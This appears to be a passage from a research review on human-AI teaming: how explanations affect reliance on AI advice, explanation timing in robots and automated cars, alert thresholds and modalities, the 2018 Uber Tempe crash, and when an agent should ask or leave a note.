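Such a disagreement can arise because "performance" counts both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Suppose an explanation only makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right, they gain 4 correct decisions and lose 1. If only 50 are right, the gains and losses cancel out. Experimenters choose how often their machine is wrong, so the same change in behaviour can look like a success in one experiment and a failure in another.

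### Explanations of AI predictions

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer law-school admission test questions with advice from an AI system. They chose a system about as accurate as the participants so that each could make up for the other's mistakes. People with the system's advice did better than people or the system alone, but adding explanations did not increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right.

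Kim and colleagues (2025) found much the same with a language model in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In an experiment with 308 people, participants were more likely to accept answers that came with an explanation, whether or not the answers were correct. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check an answer against its sources, and they need no outside knowledge to recognize a contradiction as a warning.

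Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI system and worsen them when the system was better. Whether the system explained its answers made no significant difference.

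The Australian task is an exception to that average. In the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people were right 85% of the time without recommendations and 89% of the time with them, while the recommendations themselves were right 82.5% of the time. The operator from the earlier example, who accepted 95% of right advice and rejected 70% of wrong advice, shows why such a gain can vanish as machines improve. With a program that is right 80 times in 100, the two together make 90 correct decisions. With one that is right 95 times in 100, they make about 94 (90.25 + 3.5), which is about one fewer than the program would make alone.

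If the operator's habits stay the same, the two effects balance when the program is right about 93% of the time. For an operator who accepts only 90% of right advice, they balance at 87.5%. Explanations lead operators to accept more right advice, so they keep human review useful with a more accurate program. The balance also shifts if some mistakes are worse than others. If following wrong advice is ten times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the first operator's review is worthwhile until the program is right more than 99% of the time.

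### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and they offer this as a reason why explanations so often disappoint. Many explanations describe which features of the input influenced the system. Someone who learns that the words "rich" and "smooth" led a system to call a beer review positive still has to read the review to check whether it is.

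*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies with 731 people. The studies used mazes because a person can follow a marked route without searching for the exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, which took a lot of work to solve unaided, but not in easy ones, where people could find the exit almost as quickly by themselves. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake.

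Suppose that following wrong advice wastes 60 seconds, redoing the task takes 15 seconds, checking an explanation takes 5 seconds, and either method would reveal every error. If one recommendation in five is wrong, catching the errors saves an average of 12 seconds per recommendation, so checking the explanation is worthwhile but redoing the task is not. Without an explanation, the sensible choice is to accept every recommendation. If only one recommendation in twenty is wrong, catching the errors saves an average of 3 seconds, which is less time than checking takes.

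By this reasoning, people can reasonably check a reliable program less, unless its errors waste a lot of time. If wrong advice wastes an hour rather than a minute, even a 5% error rate justifies spending up to 180 seconds on a check.

The uncrewed-vehicle experiments fit this account poorly. Comparing a few symbols with a map should take less effort than calculating six scores, yet people with the fuller display caught no more errors. Perhaps accepting the finished sums was easier still. People can accept advice without checking it or redoing the task, and in these experiments the fuller display made both checking and accepting easier. Putting the program's list of factors directly beside the factors on the map might help, because an omission would leave a visible gap. An experimenter could test this by keeping the calculations identical, varying only the layout, and measuring whether people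 correctly reject advice more often.

An AI agent that proposes a change to a program can make the change easier to check by supplying a test that fails before the change and passes afterwards. An engineer can run the test in seconds, whereas a persuasive paragraph about the cause of the fault leaves most of the checking still to do and may not describe how the agent arrived at the change. The test covers only the fault that the agent chose to test for, so the engineer still has to consider what else the change might break, but can use the time saved to do so.

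## Explaining behaviour while the work is under way

A person and a robot are building a house. The person lays blocks while the robot gathers materials and leaves them in a shared chest. Halfway through, the robot stops cutting wood and starts quarrying stone. It does this without asking for approval and will continue unless someone redirects it.

If the robot also explains that the chest has enough wood, the person can predict that it will presumably go back to cutting wood when the chest runs low. If the person opens the chest and finds no wood, they can tell that something is wrong. They can also take wood from the chest instead of cutting more.

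In the experiments on advice that people could accept or reject, nothing happened until the person decided, so reading the explanation was part of the job. In this task, the person has blocks to lay, and reading an explanation takes time away from that. The explanation may also be out of date by the time they read it.

### Scientists and a robot in the Atacama Desert

*Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007) reports two years of observing scientists who worked with a remote robot in Chile's Atacama Desert. As the robot became more autonomous, the team's questions shifted to why it had acted as it did, and the scientists spent time working out the answers.

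Suppose the scientists ask for photographs of ten sites and receive six. If the robot only follows a list, the missing four suggest a fault or lost data. A robot that makes its own decisions might also have skipped the sites to save power, or because rocks blocked the way. The scientists need to know the reason, because they would repeat the request if the robot was saving power but plan a new route if rocks were in the way. If the robot sent a note that it skipped four sites because its battery was low, they would not have to work this out themselves.

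The study shows how people come to need reasons during real work, which experiments with games cannot show. But it followed one project and had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of autonomy from other changes over the two years. It also did not test whether giving the scientists reasons would have saved time.

In a later experiment, *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks*, Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh (2008) tried to prevent misunderstandings by giving people a software stand-in for the robot that commented on their plans before the robot carried them out. People did better and worked more efficiently on an exploration task, and they formed a more accurate picture of what the robot could do.

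### Building a house in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested explanations in the video game Minecraft. The task, much like the one in the opening example, was to build a house with 89 parts. The robot could gather materials and craft some items, but only the person could also build. Part of the screen always showed the robot's view of the game.

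One version of the display added a short phrase for the robot's current action, such as "Chop Birch Wood". Another showed a decision tree of the conditions the robot checked and highlighted the branch it took. Only the tree explains the robot's choice, since the phrase is a status message that gives no reason.

The researchers first showed 48 people recorded games, pausing every two minutes to ask factual questions. Then 30 other people built the house, first alone and then three times with the robot, once with each display and once with neither. All 30 had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. After the experiment, the researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built alone.

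| Display | People who only watched | Novices who built | Experts who built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase naming the action | Understood the robot's decisions better | Finished sooner | Finished later (both displays combined) |
| Decision tree | Understood them better still, and predicted the robot's actions better | No gain | Finished later (both displays combined) |

The tree did the most to help watchers predict the robot, but it did not speed up either group of builders. Novices gained from knowing what the robot was doing, and the experiment found no evidence that knowing why saved anyone time. People still rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation. Harbers and colleagues had found something similar in the block game, where people felt better informed but finished no sooner.

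### Why the experts slowed down

Paleja and colleagues suggest that the displays distracted the experts and gave them little information they needed. The robot already helped well because the researchers had tuned its behaviour in a pilot study, and an experienced player could probably guess most of what it would do.

This account can explain why the same display helps one player and slows another. Suppose a player glances at the display 60 times for two seconds each, which takes 120 seconds in total, and saves 20 seconds each time it stops them from fetching something the robot is already fetching. A novice who avoids ten such trips gains 80 seconds overall, while an expert who would have made only three loses 60.

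One comparison supports the distraction account. About half of the participants also saw the robot's guess about what they were doing, such as "Human is Building". Experts who saw this extra information took significantly longer than experts who didn't. But only 17 experts were split between the two groups, so a few slow builders could have had a large influence on the result.

The researchers did not track where people looked, and they did not report a difference in workload ratings. Experts may also have slowed down because they tried to use the explanations. The robot chose its actions partly from its estimate of what the person was doing, so a player who understood the tree could change their behaviour to get different help. Trying this out takes time, though it might be worthwhile on a longer job.

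The slowdown among experts needs to be replicated. It was only just significant (p ≈ 0.04), and the researchers divided participants into novices and experts after seeing the data. They also tested each group separately, which does not directly show that the groups responded differently. But the way they divided participants cannot alone have produced the slowdown, because they compared each person's builds with and without explanations.

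A good way to test for distraction would be to fill the same part of the screen with changing but meaningless text, like the random arrows in one of the Overcooked experiments. If this slowed experts as much as real explanations did, distraction would be the likely cause. If only real explanations slowed them, the experts were probably trying to use the explanations.

### Newer experiments in fast games

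*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) examines the same question in the game Overcooked. The 38 participants, most of them experienced gamers, each played four 80-second games with a software cook. One group read messages such as "Now I'll" followed by the cook's next subtask, another heard them, and a third received none. Because the messages announced actions, this experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of giving reasons.

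Teams without messages averaged 125 points and teams with messages averaged 114, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). Given the margin of error, the effect of messages could be anything from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. The result is in the same direction as Paleja's finding for experts but does not confirm it.

Fernandes and Sardinha find the rate of improvement more encouraging. Teams with messages improved by 9.3 points per game, compared with 4.6 for teams without them (p = 0.09). Together with the average scores, these rates imply that teams with messages started about 18 points behind and were still about 4 behind in the last game. People may have needed a few games to get used to the messages, or the groups may have differed in skill from the start.

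Several people in the text group did not notice the messages until the later games, because they were watching the middle of the screen. If distraction had lowered the scores, this group should have scored higher than the group that heard the messages. Its average was slightly lower, at 113 compared with 116, although the groups were too small for the difference to be strong evidence. People who heard the messages felt a significantly weaker bond with the cook than people in either of the other groups, possibly because the cook often announced one thing and then did another.

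People who work with a partner built on a language model still have to find time to talk with it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 68 people make burgers in a version of Overcooked with a partner that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Teams did worse when both partners could send messages than when only one or neither could. Most participants thought messages added to their burden, and they relied more on the partner's behaviour than on its words to understand it.

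Since one-way messages did less harm, writing messages may have hindered people more than reading them. The partner's messages also included more than explanations, so the experiment cannot show what effect explanations alone would have had. A stronger model might write more useful messages, but the pace of the game leaves little time to read them. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) describes a later version of this kitchen in which the game moves forward one step every quarter of a second while beef burns and orders expire. If a player takes three seconds to read a message, the game moves forward 12 steps in that time.

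### What drivers hear when a car brakes by itself

Drivers who share control with a car may have only a second or two to use a message. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. One group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the fourth heard nothing.

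Students who heard only the action ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. According to the paper's abstract, hearing the reason alone also improved driving, but in the results it made no difference among students who were not told the action.

Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" led drivers to rely too much on the car, even though they still had to steer. Drivers may also have looked around for the cause of the braking instead of watching the road. The researchers tested neither idea, and the difference may be due to chance. Of the six measures of safe driving, only this one differed significantly between the groups, and the number of collisions did not. The reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, slightly above the stricter threshold of 0.008 that six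 comparisons would call for.

Drivers had a higher opinion of the car when the message included a reason. Yet the combined message made them the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated, which the researchers attributed to too much information. Its length and word order may also have been a problem. At three words a second, the word "obstacle" comes 1.7 seconds into the message, but the message came only about one second before the braking. Drivers may therefore have felt the car brake before they heard why. "Obstacle ahead, braking" would give the reason first.

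### Before or after the action

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, tested the timing of explanations in a simulated self-driving car. The 32 participants each took four rides, with three unexpected events per ride. On one ride, the car explained each action seven seconds in advance, as in "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On another, it explained within a second afterwards, as in "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." On a third, it explained and then asked for permission to act. On the remaining ride, it gave no explanations.

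People trusted the car significantly more when it explained in advance than on any other ride. Explaining afterwards gave no clear benefit, and averaged across the two timings, explanations did not significantly increase trust (p = 0.48). Neither anxiety nor workload differed significantly between the rides. People did not trust the car more when it asked for permission than when it stayed silent, and they thought it less intelligent when it asked than when it explained in advance and went ahead.

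However, each kind of explanation always came with its own set of events. The ride with late explanations included a truck that stopped abruptly, while the ride with early ones included a slow, oversized vehicle. A sudden lane change around a stopped truck might lower trust regardless of the explanation. Giving different people early or late explanations of the same events would have ruled this out.

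Du and colleagues argue that timing also explains why earlier studies disagreed. In three studies, the car explained its actions in advance, and people responded well to at least some of the explanations. Körber and colleagues (2018) gave the reason after the car had asked the driver to take over, and found no significant increase in trust. But drivers in that study felt they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers, so a late explanation may still help a driver learn when the car is likely to need help. Du's experiment could not detect this benefit because it measured attitudes and its riders never had to drive.

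*When2Talk* (2026) lists several factors besides timing that affect how people judge a car's explanations, including perceived risk, the difficulty of the driving, whether the explanation is correct and the listener's culture. A rule based on a dozen simulated events may not hold when these factors vary.

### Spare time, surprise and a decision to make

An explanation given during the work is most likely to help someone who has time to take it in, did not expect the action and can change what they do in response. No experiment has varied all three conditions, so the evidence comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

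Time is the easiest of the three for a designer to check. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) argues that when a person can take over from an AI agent at any moment, explaining each situation and expecting an immediate decision may not be feasible. It proposes showing people examples of the agent's overall behaviour beforehand. A driver could similarly learn before setting off that the car brakes for debris, and would then need only a short warning on the road.

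Explanations matter more when an action is surprising, because people can often work out the reason for an action they expected. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot on a track reported obstacles and its turns around them. Adding that it turned "in order to avoid a collision" did not improve people's situation awareness or performance, which is unsurprising, since few people would have imagined another reason. In a survey of 30 people for *What's Happening* (2025), 21 felt uneasy when they could not understand an automated car's behaviour, particularly when it did something unexpected. The survey did not test whether understanding the car's behaviour would help people respond better.

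*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) reports a larger test, a game in which each of 279 people walked to a numbered station while a software partner tried to infer which station they were heading for and bring the right tool. Some people could see which stations the partner had not yet ruled out, so they could tell why it was waiting and choose a path that made their destination clearer. The score counted steps rather than time, so studying the display did not lower it.

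Even so, people with the display needed no fewer steps than people without it (p = 0.97). Many of those without it had already tried to signal their destination early, and most people in every group could tell that the partner was following their direction of movement. The display probably added little to what they could already see. It did seem to change how some people thought about the game, as about half of those who always saw it described trying to steer the partner. ChatGPT analysed the written answers to get that figure, and one of the researchers checked the analysis.

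The remaining condition is that the reason can change what the person does. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a game in which a software soldier defends a villager whom a person controls. Without an explanation, the two may stay side by side. A person who understands what the soldier needs can choose a position that lets it attack nearby skeletons while the farming continues. Riders in Du's automated car had no such choice on most rides, so an explanation could affect only how they felt, though that may still matter to a nervous passenger.

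The three conditions can conflict. A car brakes hardest when something unexpected appears, which is also when the driver has the least time to listen. A designer can split the message, giving "Obstacle ahead" at once and the details once the road is clear. The details come too late to help the driver avoid the obstacle, but they may help the driver decide whether to leave the automation on for the rest of the trip.

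## Alerts

An alert is meant to direct a person's attention, so its value depends on how often earlier alerts were worth attending to. A driver who hears "Obstacle ahead" from a car that has always been right can brake before looking for the obstacle. If the car has raised the same alarm for a dozen plastic bags, the driver will probably look first and may then brake too late.

### A detector with a threshold

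Most alerts come from a detector that combines its evidence into a score and triggers when the score passes a threshold. For example, a program might score each step an AI agent is about to take by how likely the step is to delete data somebody needs. Harmful steps usually score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap because deleting temporary files looks a lot like deleting a customer's records.

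For a detector, a hit is an alarm when there is an event, a miss is silence when there is an event, and a false alarm is an alarm when there is none. (In the experiments on advice, a hit meant that a person accepted correct advice.) Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits but also produces more false alarms. Raising it does the reverse.

The chance that an alert is true also depends on how common the event is. If p is the proportion of cases with an event, H the proportion of events that the detector catches, and F the proportion of harmless cases that set it off, then

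P(event | alert) = p × H / [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

Suppose 1% of the agent's steps are harmful, and the detector catches 95% of those but also sounds for 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 steps, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and sounds for 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. An engineer who looks into all 590 alerts will find a harmful step in about 16% of them.

If the scores of harmful and harmless steps follow bell curves of equal width, other thresholds for the same detector would give these results:

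| Threshold | Harmful steps caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Chance that an alert is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Middle | 83 | 99 | 46% |
| High | 58 | 10 | 85% |

Moving from the low threshold to the middle one removes 396 false alarms and adds 12 misses. The middle threshold is better unless a miss does more than 33 times as much harm as a false alarm, as losing a customer database might well do. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better detector, whose scores for harmful and harmless steps overlap less. If a detector caught 95 harmful steps with 99 false alarms, about half of its alerts would be correct.

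This calculation counts the same loss for every false alarm, such as a minute of the engineer's time. It leaves out how false alarms change people's response to the next alert.

### Compliance and reliance

The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people can depend on an alert. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for when it sounds, and reliance as the tendency not to act while it is silent. Reliance has a narrower meaning here than in "overreliance", which covers following any machine when it is wrong.

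With the low threshold, the engineer should comply cautiously, because only 16% of the alerts are true. But when no alert sounds, nothing is wrong in 9,405 of 9,410 cases, so the engineer can safely do other work until one does. In theory, false alarms therefore reduce only compliance, and misses reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to track a target that kept drifting away. They also had to press a key when a gauge left its safe range, which they could tell only by reading an awkward dial and doing a sum. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and three groups had an aid that spoke a word when it registered the gauge as out of range. The students with an unreliable aid knew in advance which kind of error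 it would make.

| Aid | Alerts that were true | Silences that were right | Sensitivity to failures (d′) | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

As the theory predicts, students whose aid missed failures kept checking the gauge, and their tracking suffered, but they responded to alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid.

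False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Students whose aid gave false alarms took longer to respond to true alerts, presumably because they checked the gauge first, and they still accepted 35% of the false ones. They were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. Their tracking was also poor in the periods before any alert sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 for the group with misses and roughly 100 to 130 for the other two groups. They could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent, because it never missed a failure.

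Their final answers do not show this loss of reliance. When nothing was wrong and the aid was silent, they agreed with it 92% of the time, compared with 93% in the group with the perfect aid. The tracking shows the extra effort they put into reaching those answers, which would not have appeared in a study that recorded only whether people caught failures.

In an earlier experiment, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes during simulated drone flights (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). Frequent false alarms led people to look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks, but the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

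Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may lower trust in the aid as a whole because they are more noticeable than misses. The sounds themselves may also have been disruptive. The aid prone to false alarms sounded 72 times in 80 trials, the perfect aid 40 times, and the aid prone to misses only eight times. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the sounds, which would require each aid to sound equally often.

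Later researchers tested aids that were right between 55% and 100% of the time and found that each kind of error can reduce both compliance and reliance. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and misses greatly reduced reliance, but each also slightly reduced the other response. The distinction between compliance and reliance therefore still helps designers predict the main harm from each kind of error, but they cannot assume that the other response will be unaffected.

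Failures are much rarer in real use than in the laboratory. The aid that was prone to false alarms sounded in 80% of the trials that had no failure. If failures occurred in 1% of trials instead of half, only about one in 80 of its alerts would be true. People would probably comply even less than the students did.

### When a fixed threshold speaks too early or too late

In their ten challenges for automation, Klein and his co-authors complain that designers usually respond to hidden trouble by adding an alarm with a fixed threshold. They argue that such alarms go off too early, and therefore too often, or too late, leaving the crew little time to prepare.

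Suppose an alarm sounds when the autopilot on the iced aircraft has turned the control wheel by 15 of its 20 degrees. If the ice forces it to turn the wheel two more degrees each minute, the pilots get two and a half minutes' warning before it reaches its limit. If the ice builds up five times as fast, they get 30 seconds. If a gust briefly requires 16 degrees, the alarm sounds even though the autopilot is working well.

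An alarm based on the time remaining would handle the ice better. The program could divide the unused range by the rate at which the autopilot is using it, and sound the alarm when the result falls below two minutes. The alarm would sound at 16 degrees in slow icing and almost at once in fast icing. Gusts would still be a problem because they briefly use up the range very quickly. The program could average the rate over 20 seconds, but the pilots would then lose up to 20 seconds of warning.

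A display can also show continuously how close a limit is and leave the judgement to the person, as the indicator did in the driving experiment by Monsaingeon and colleagues. Such an indicator produces no false alarms, but it helps only someone who notices it.

### Alerts that show how likely the event is

A detector with a single threshold gives the same signal for a slight chance of a problem as for a near certainty, but one with several thresholds can give a different signal for each level of likelihood. Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, describes "likelihood alarm displays", proposed by Sorkin and two colleagues in 1988, which show whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. Under a high workload, these displays were more effective than ordinary alarms in helping operators decide whether and when to interrupt other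 work.

The program that watches the AI agent could use all three of its thresholds at once:

| Signal | True alerts | False alarms | Chance that the alert is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (between the low and middle thresholds) | 12 | 396 | 3% |
| Medium (between the middle and high thresholds) | 25 | 89 | 22% |
| Strong (above the high threshold) | 58 | 10 | 85% |

The detector still catches 95 harmful steps and raises 495 false alarms. But the engineer can now stop the agent at once for the 68 strong alerts, look at the medium ones soon, and review the mild ones at the end of the day, if the agent can wait that long or the deletion can be undone. Labeling the medium alerts "probable" would be misleading, since nearly four in five are false. A designer who tests the program on an equal mix of harmful and harmless steps will not notice this, because harmful steps are much rarer in actual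 use.

The confidence labels that Tatasciore and colleagues tested had no significant effect overall, so graded alerts may not help much either. But people in that experiment had to judge every recommendation anyway, whereas a graded alert mainly helps someone who is busy with another task. The best test would therefore measure performance on that task as well as the number of events caught.

### Touch and the edge of vision

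An accurate alert still fails if nobody notices it, and pilots often miss the small text that indicates a mode change. People can notice a signal through touch or peripheral vision while they are looking at something else.

Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes an experiment by Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter with 21 flight instructors in a simulator. One group learned of mode changes from the usual visual display, another from a vibration on the wrist, and a third from both. The visual-only group noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two noticed nearly all of them. For most events, pilots who felt the vibration also responded about a second sooner, and in one case they took about two seconds instead of five.

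In a related experiment, Mark Nikolic and Sarter tested two visual signals that pilots could notice at the edge of their vision: a more conspicuous version of the usual mode display and a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors. Sarter reports that both improved detection without harming the pilots' other tasks, but that pilots still missed many changes. The advantage of touch was greatest when pilots were busiest. In a follow-up experiment, pilots noticed fewer peripheral signals against a moving background of similar colours, like that of a modern cockpit.

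The signals also indicated which of two kinds of mode change had occurred, either by colour or by vibration on the inner or outer side of the wrist. Pilots misidentified only one of 576 changes signalled by colour and seven of 168 signalled by touch. This comparison makes the colours look somewhat better than they were, because a change that a pilot missed altogether could not count as misidentified.

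These pilots knew that detecting mode changes was part of their job, so the 83% is probably higher than the rate for crews on an ordinary flight. That would leave more room for touch to help. But pilots sometimes failed to notice the vibration while using that arm to work the controls, and a shaking aircraft could mask it. Each group in the vibration experiment also had only seven members.

Tactile alerts have worked less well for telling pilots what to do. In a Dutch experiment, 24 private pilots flew through a sudden change of wind with a control stick that vibrated unevenly to indicate a direction. They performed no better than without the vibrations, although they seemed to learn the task faster.

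### Asking a driver to take over

Some automated cars let drivers read or watch films, and then issue a takeover request when the automation approaches a limit. The driver has to notice the request, look at the road, work out what is wrong, get hands and feet to the controls, and act.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They used a statistical model of all the studies to estimate how changing one factor at a time would affect the takeover time of a driver who hears an urgent request while doing a hands-free visual task, with no other traffic to consider.

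| Situation | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| The situation just described | 2.15 seconds |
| With a vibration as well as the sound | 1.80 seconds |
| Without the sound | 2.66 seconds |
| With a device in the hand | 2.71 seconds |
| With other road users to consider | 2.58 seconds |
| With low urgency | 3.43 seconds |

A sound thus saves about half a second in the model. In experiments that made direct comparisons with a purely visual request, a sound and a vibration each saved 1.41 seconds, but each comparison rests on at most five studies. By both estimates, a silent light is a poor way to alert somebody who is looking at a phone. Drivers responded no faster when the request also indicated where the hazard was, though this might still help them choose the right manoeuvre.

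Drivers take longer to take over when they have more notice. One earlier review found that they took 1.14 seconds on average with three seconds' notice and 3.04 seconds with seven, using about half of the extra four seconds and leaving the rest as a margin. Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seating position first. A quick takeover may therefore be a sign of danger, and some studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered violently. Zhang and colleagues recommend building longer-range sensors instead of designing new kinds of request, which may save only a little time.

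Drivers also take over faster when they are prepared. They were one second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, for example from the weather or because it came at regular intervals. In many experiments the same person takes over repeatedly, so the average times may be too short for a driver who has not had to take over in months.

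Average response times are also a weak guide to safety, because the drivers who respond slowest are the ones who crash. Some experimenters left out participants who never responded, which makes the averages look even better. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a slow response cannot hurt anyone.

In a newer review, researchers applied a similar analysis to 51 studies. Takeover requests were associated with takeover times about 65% shorter, and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, with times about 15% shorter. The estimate for requests is much larger than the 0.58-second difference that Zhang and colleagues found between having a request and having none. Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers took longer when they had to consider other road users, whereas the newer review found shorter times in heavier traffic. Both findings could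 be true if busy roads make drivers more watchful but also give them more to check. However, studies with and without heavy traffic differ in other ways, so only an experiment that varied traffic and urgency separately could show which explanation is right.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the car to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the impact.

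The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the system changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber had programmed the system to hold back hard braking for one second at that point, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During this second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the second began. It sounded an alert only when the second ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

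At 44 miles an hour, the car covered about 20 metres a second. With full braking it could stop in about 21 metres, so the operator had to brake at least 1.1 seconds before the impact to avoid it.

| Event | Time before impact | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors first detect the pedestrian | 5.6 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Volvo's own collision warning would have sounded | 2.5 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
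| Uber's system recognises the emergency | 1.2 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Uber's alert sounds | 0.2 seconds | None |

The NTSB gives a more cautious estimate of 3.5 seconds for the first of these margins. On either estimate, an alert issued when the system recognised the emergency would have come too late for the operator to stop the car. The more serious failure was that the system took more than four seconds to recognise the emergency.

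The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and emergency braking, both of which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked ideally, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact. The warning alone might not have been enough, because drivers who are looking at something else take about two seconds to respond to an urgent sound. Earlier in the same trip, the operator had taken three seconds to respond to an alert that the automation was about to disengage. Volvo's automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before the impact, and it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations without driver input.

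Volvo's design sounds a warning more than a second before it brakes, which makes sense because a needless beep does much less harm than a needless emergency stop. Uber could also have set a lower threshold for alerting the operator than for braking. If that threshold had been too low, operators would have learned to ignore the sound, as false alarms slowed the students with the gauge. But Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, so its engineers could have used recordings of those trips to estimate how many false warnings each threshold would produce.

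The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor management of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's warning and emergency braking could stay on.

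## Deciding when to speak and when to ask

An analyst asks an AI agent for a report on last quarter's sales. The company's financial year starts in February, so "last quarter" could mean January to March or February to April. The agent can choose one silently, choose one and mention it in a note, or ask the analyst, either at once or after the analyst finishes a phone call.

A detector with a fixed threshold only has to decide whether to sound an alert. The agent also has to consider how useful an answer would be and plan for the analyst not replying.

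### Asking, guessing or leaving a note

A simple rule is to ask when the chance that the answer would prevent a mistake, multiplied by the harm the mistake would do, is greater than the harm of interrupting. Suppose that redoing the report for the right quarter takes 30 minutes and that a question takes 2 minutes of the analyst's time, including getting back to other work. If there is a 10% chance that the agent has the wrong quarter, guessing wastes an average of 3 minutes, so the agent should ask. At 5%, the average is 1.5 minutes, so the agent should proceed. The break-even point is 2 / 30, or about 7%.

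The rule counts only mistakes that the answer would prevent. If the analyst also does not know which quarter the director wants, the question takes 2 minutes and prevents no mistakes.

A note is cheaper than a question but less reliable. Suppose that "Using the financial quarter" takes 12 seconds to read, and that the analyst reads it early enough to prevent one mistake in four. The average losses are then:

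| Chance that the agent has the wrong quarter | Guess silently | Guess and leave a note | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 minutes | 0.7 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 5% | 1.5 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10% | 3 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2 minutes |

With these numbers, the agent should say nothing when it is almost sure, leave a note when it has a slight doubt, and ask when the doubt is larger. A more noticeable note would prevent more mistakes, so asking would be worthwhile less often.

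An answer helps an agent most before it starts work. If the agent asks halfway through a 30-minute job, it may already have wasted 15 minutes, and the answer can save only the remaining 15.

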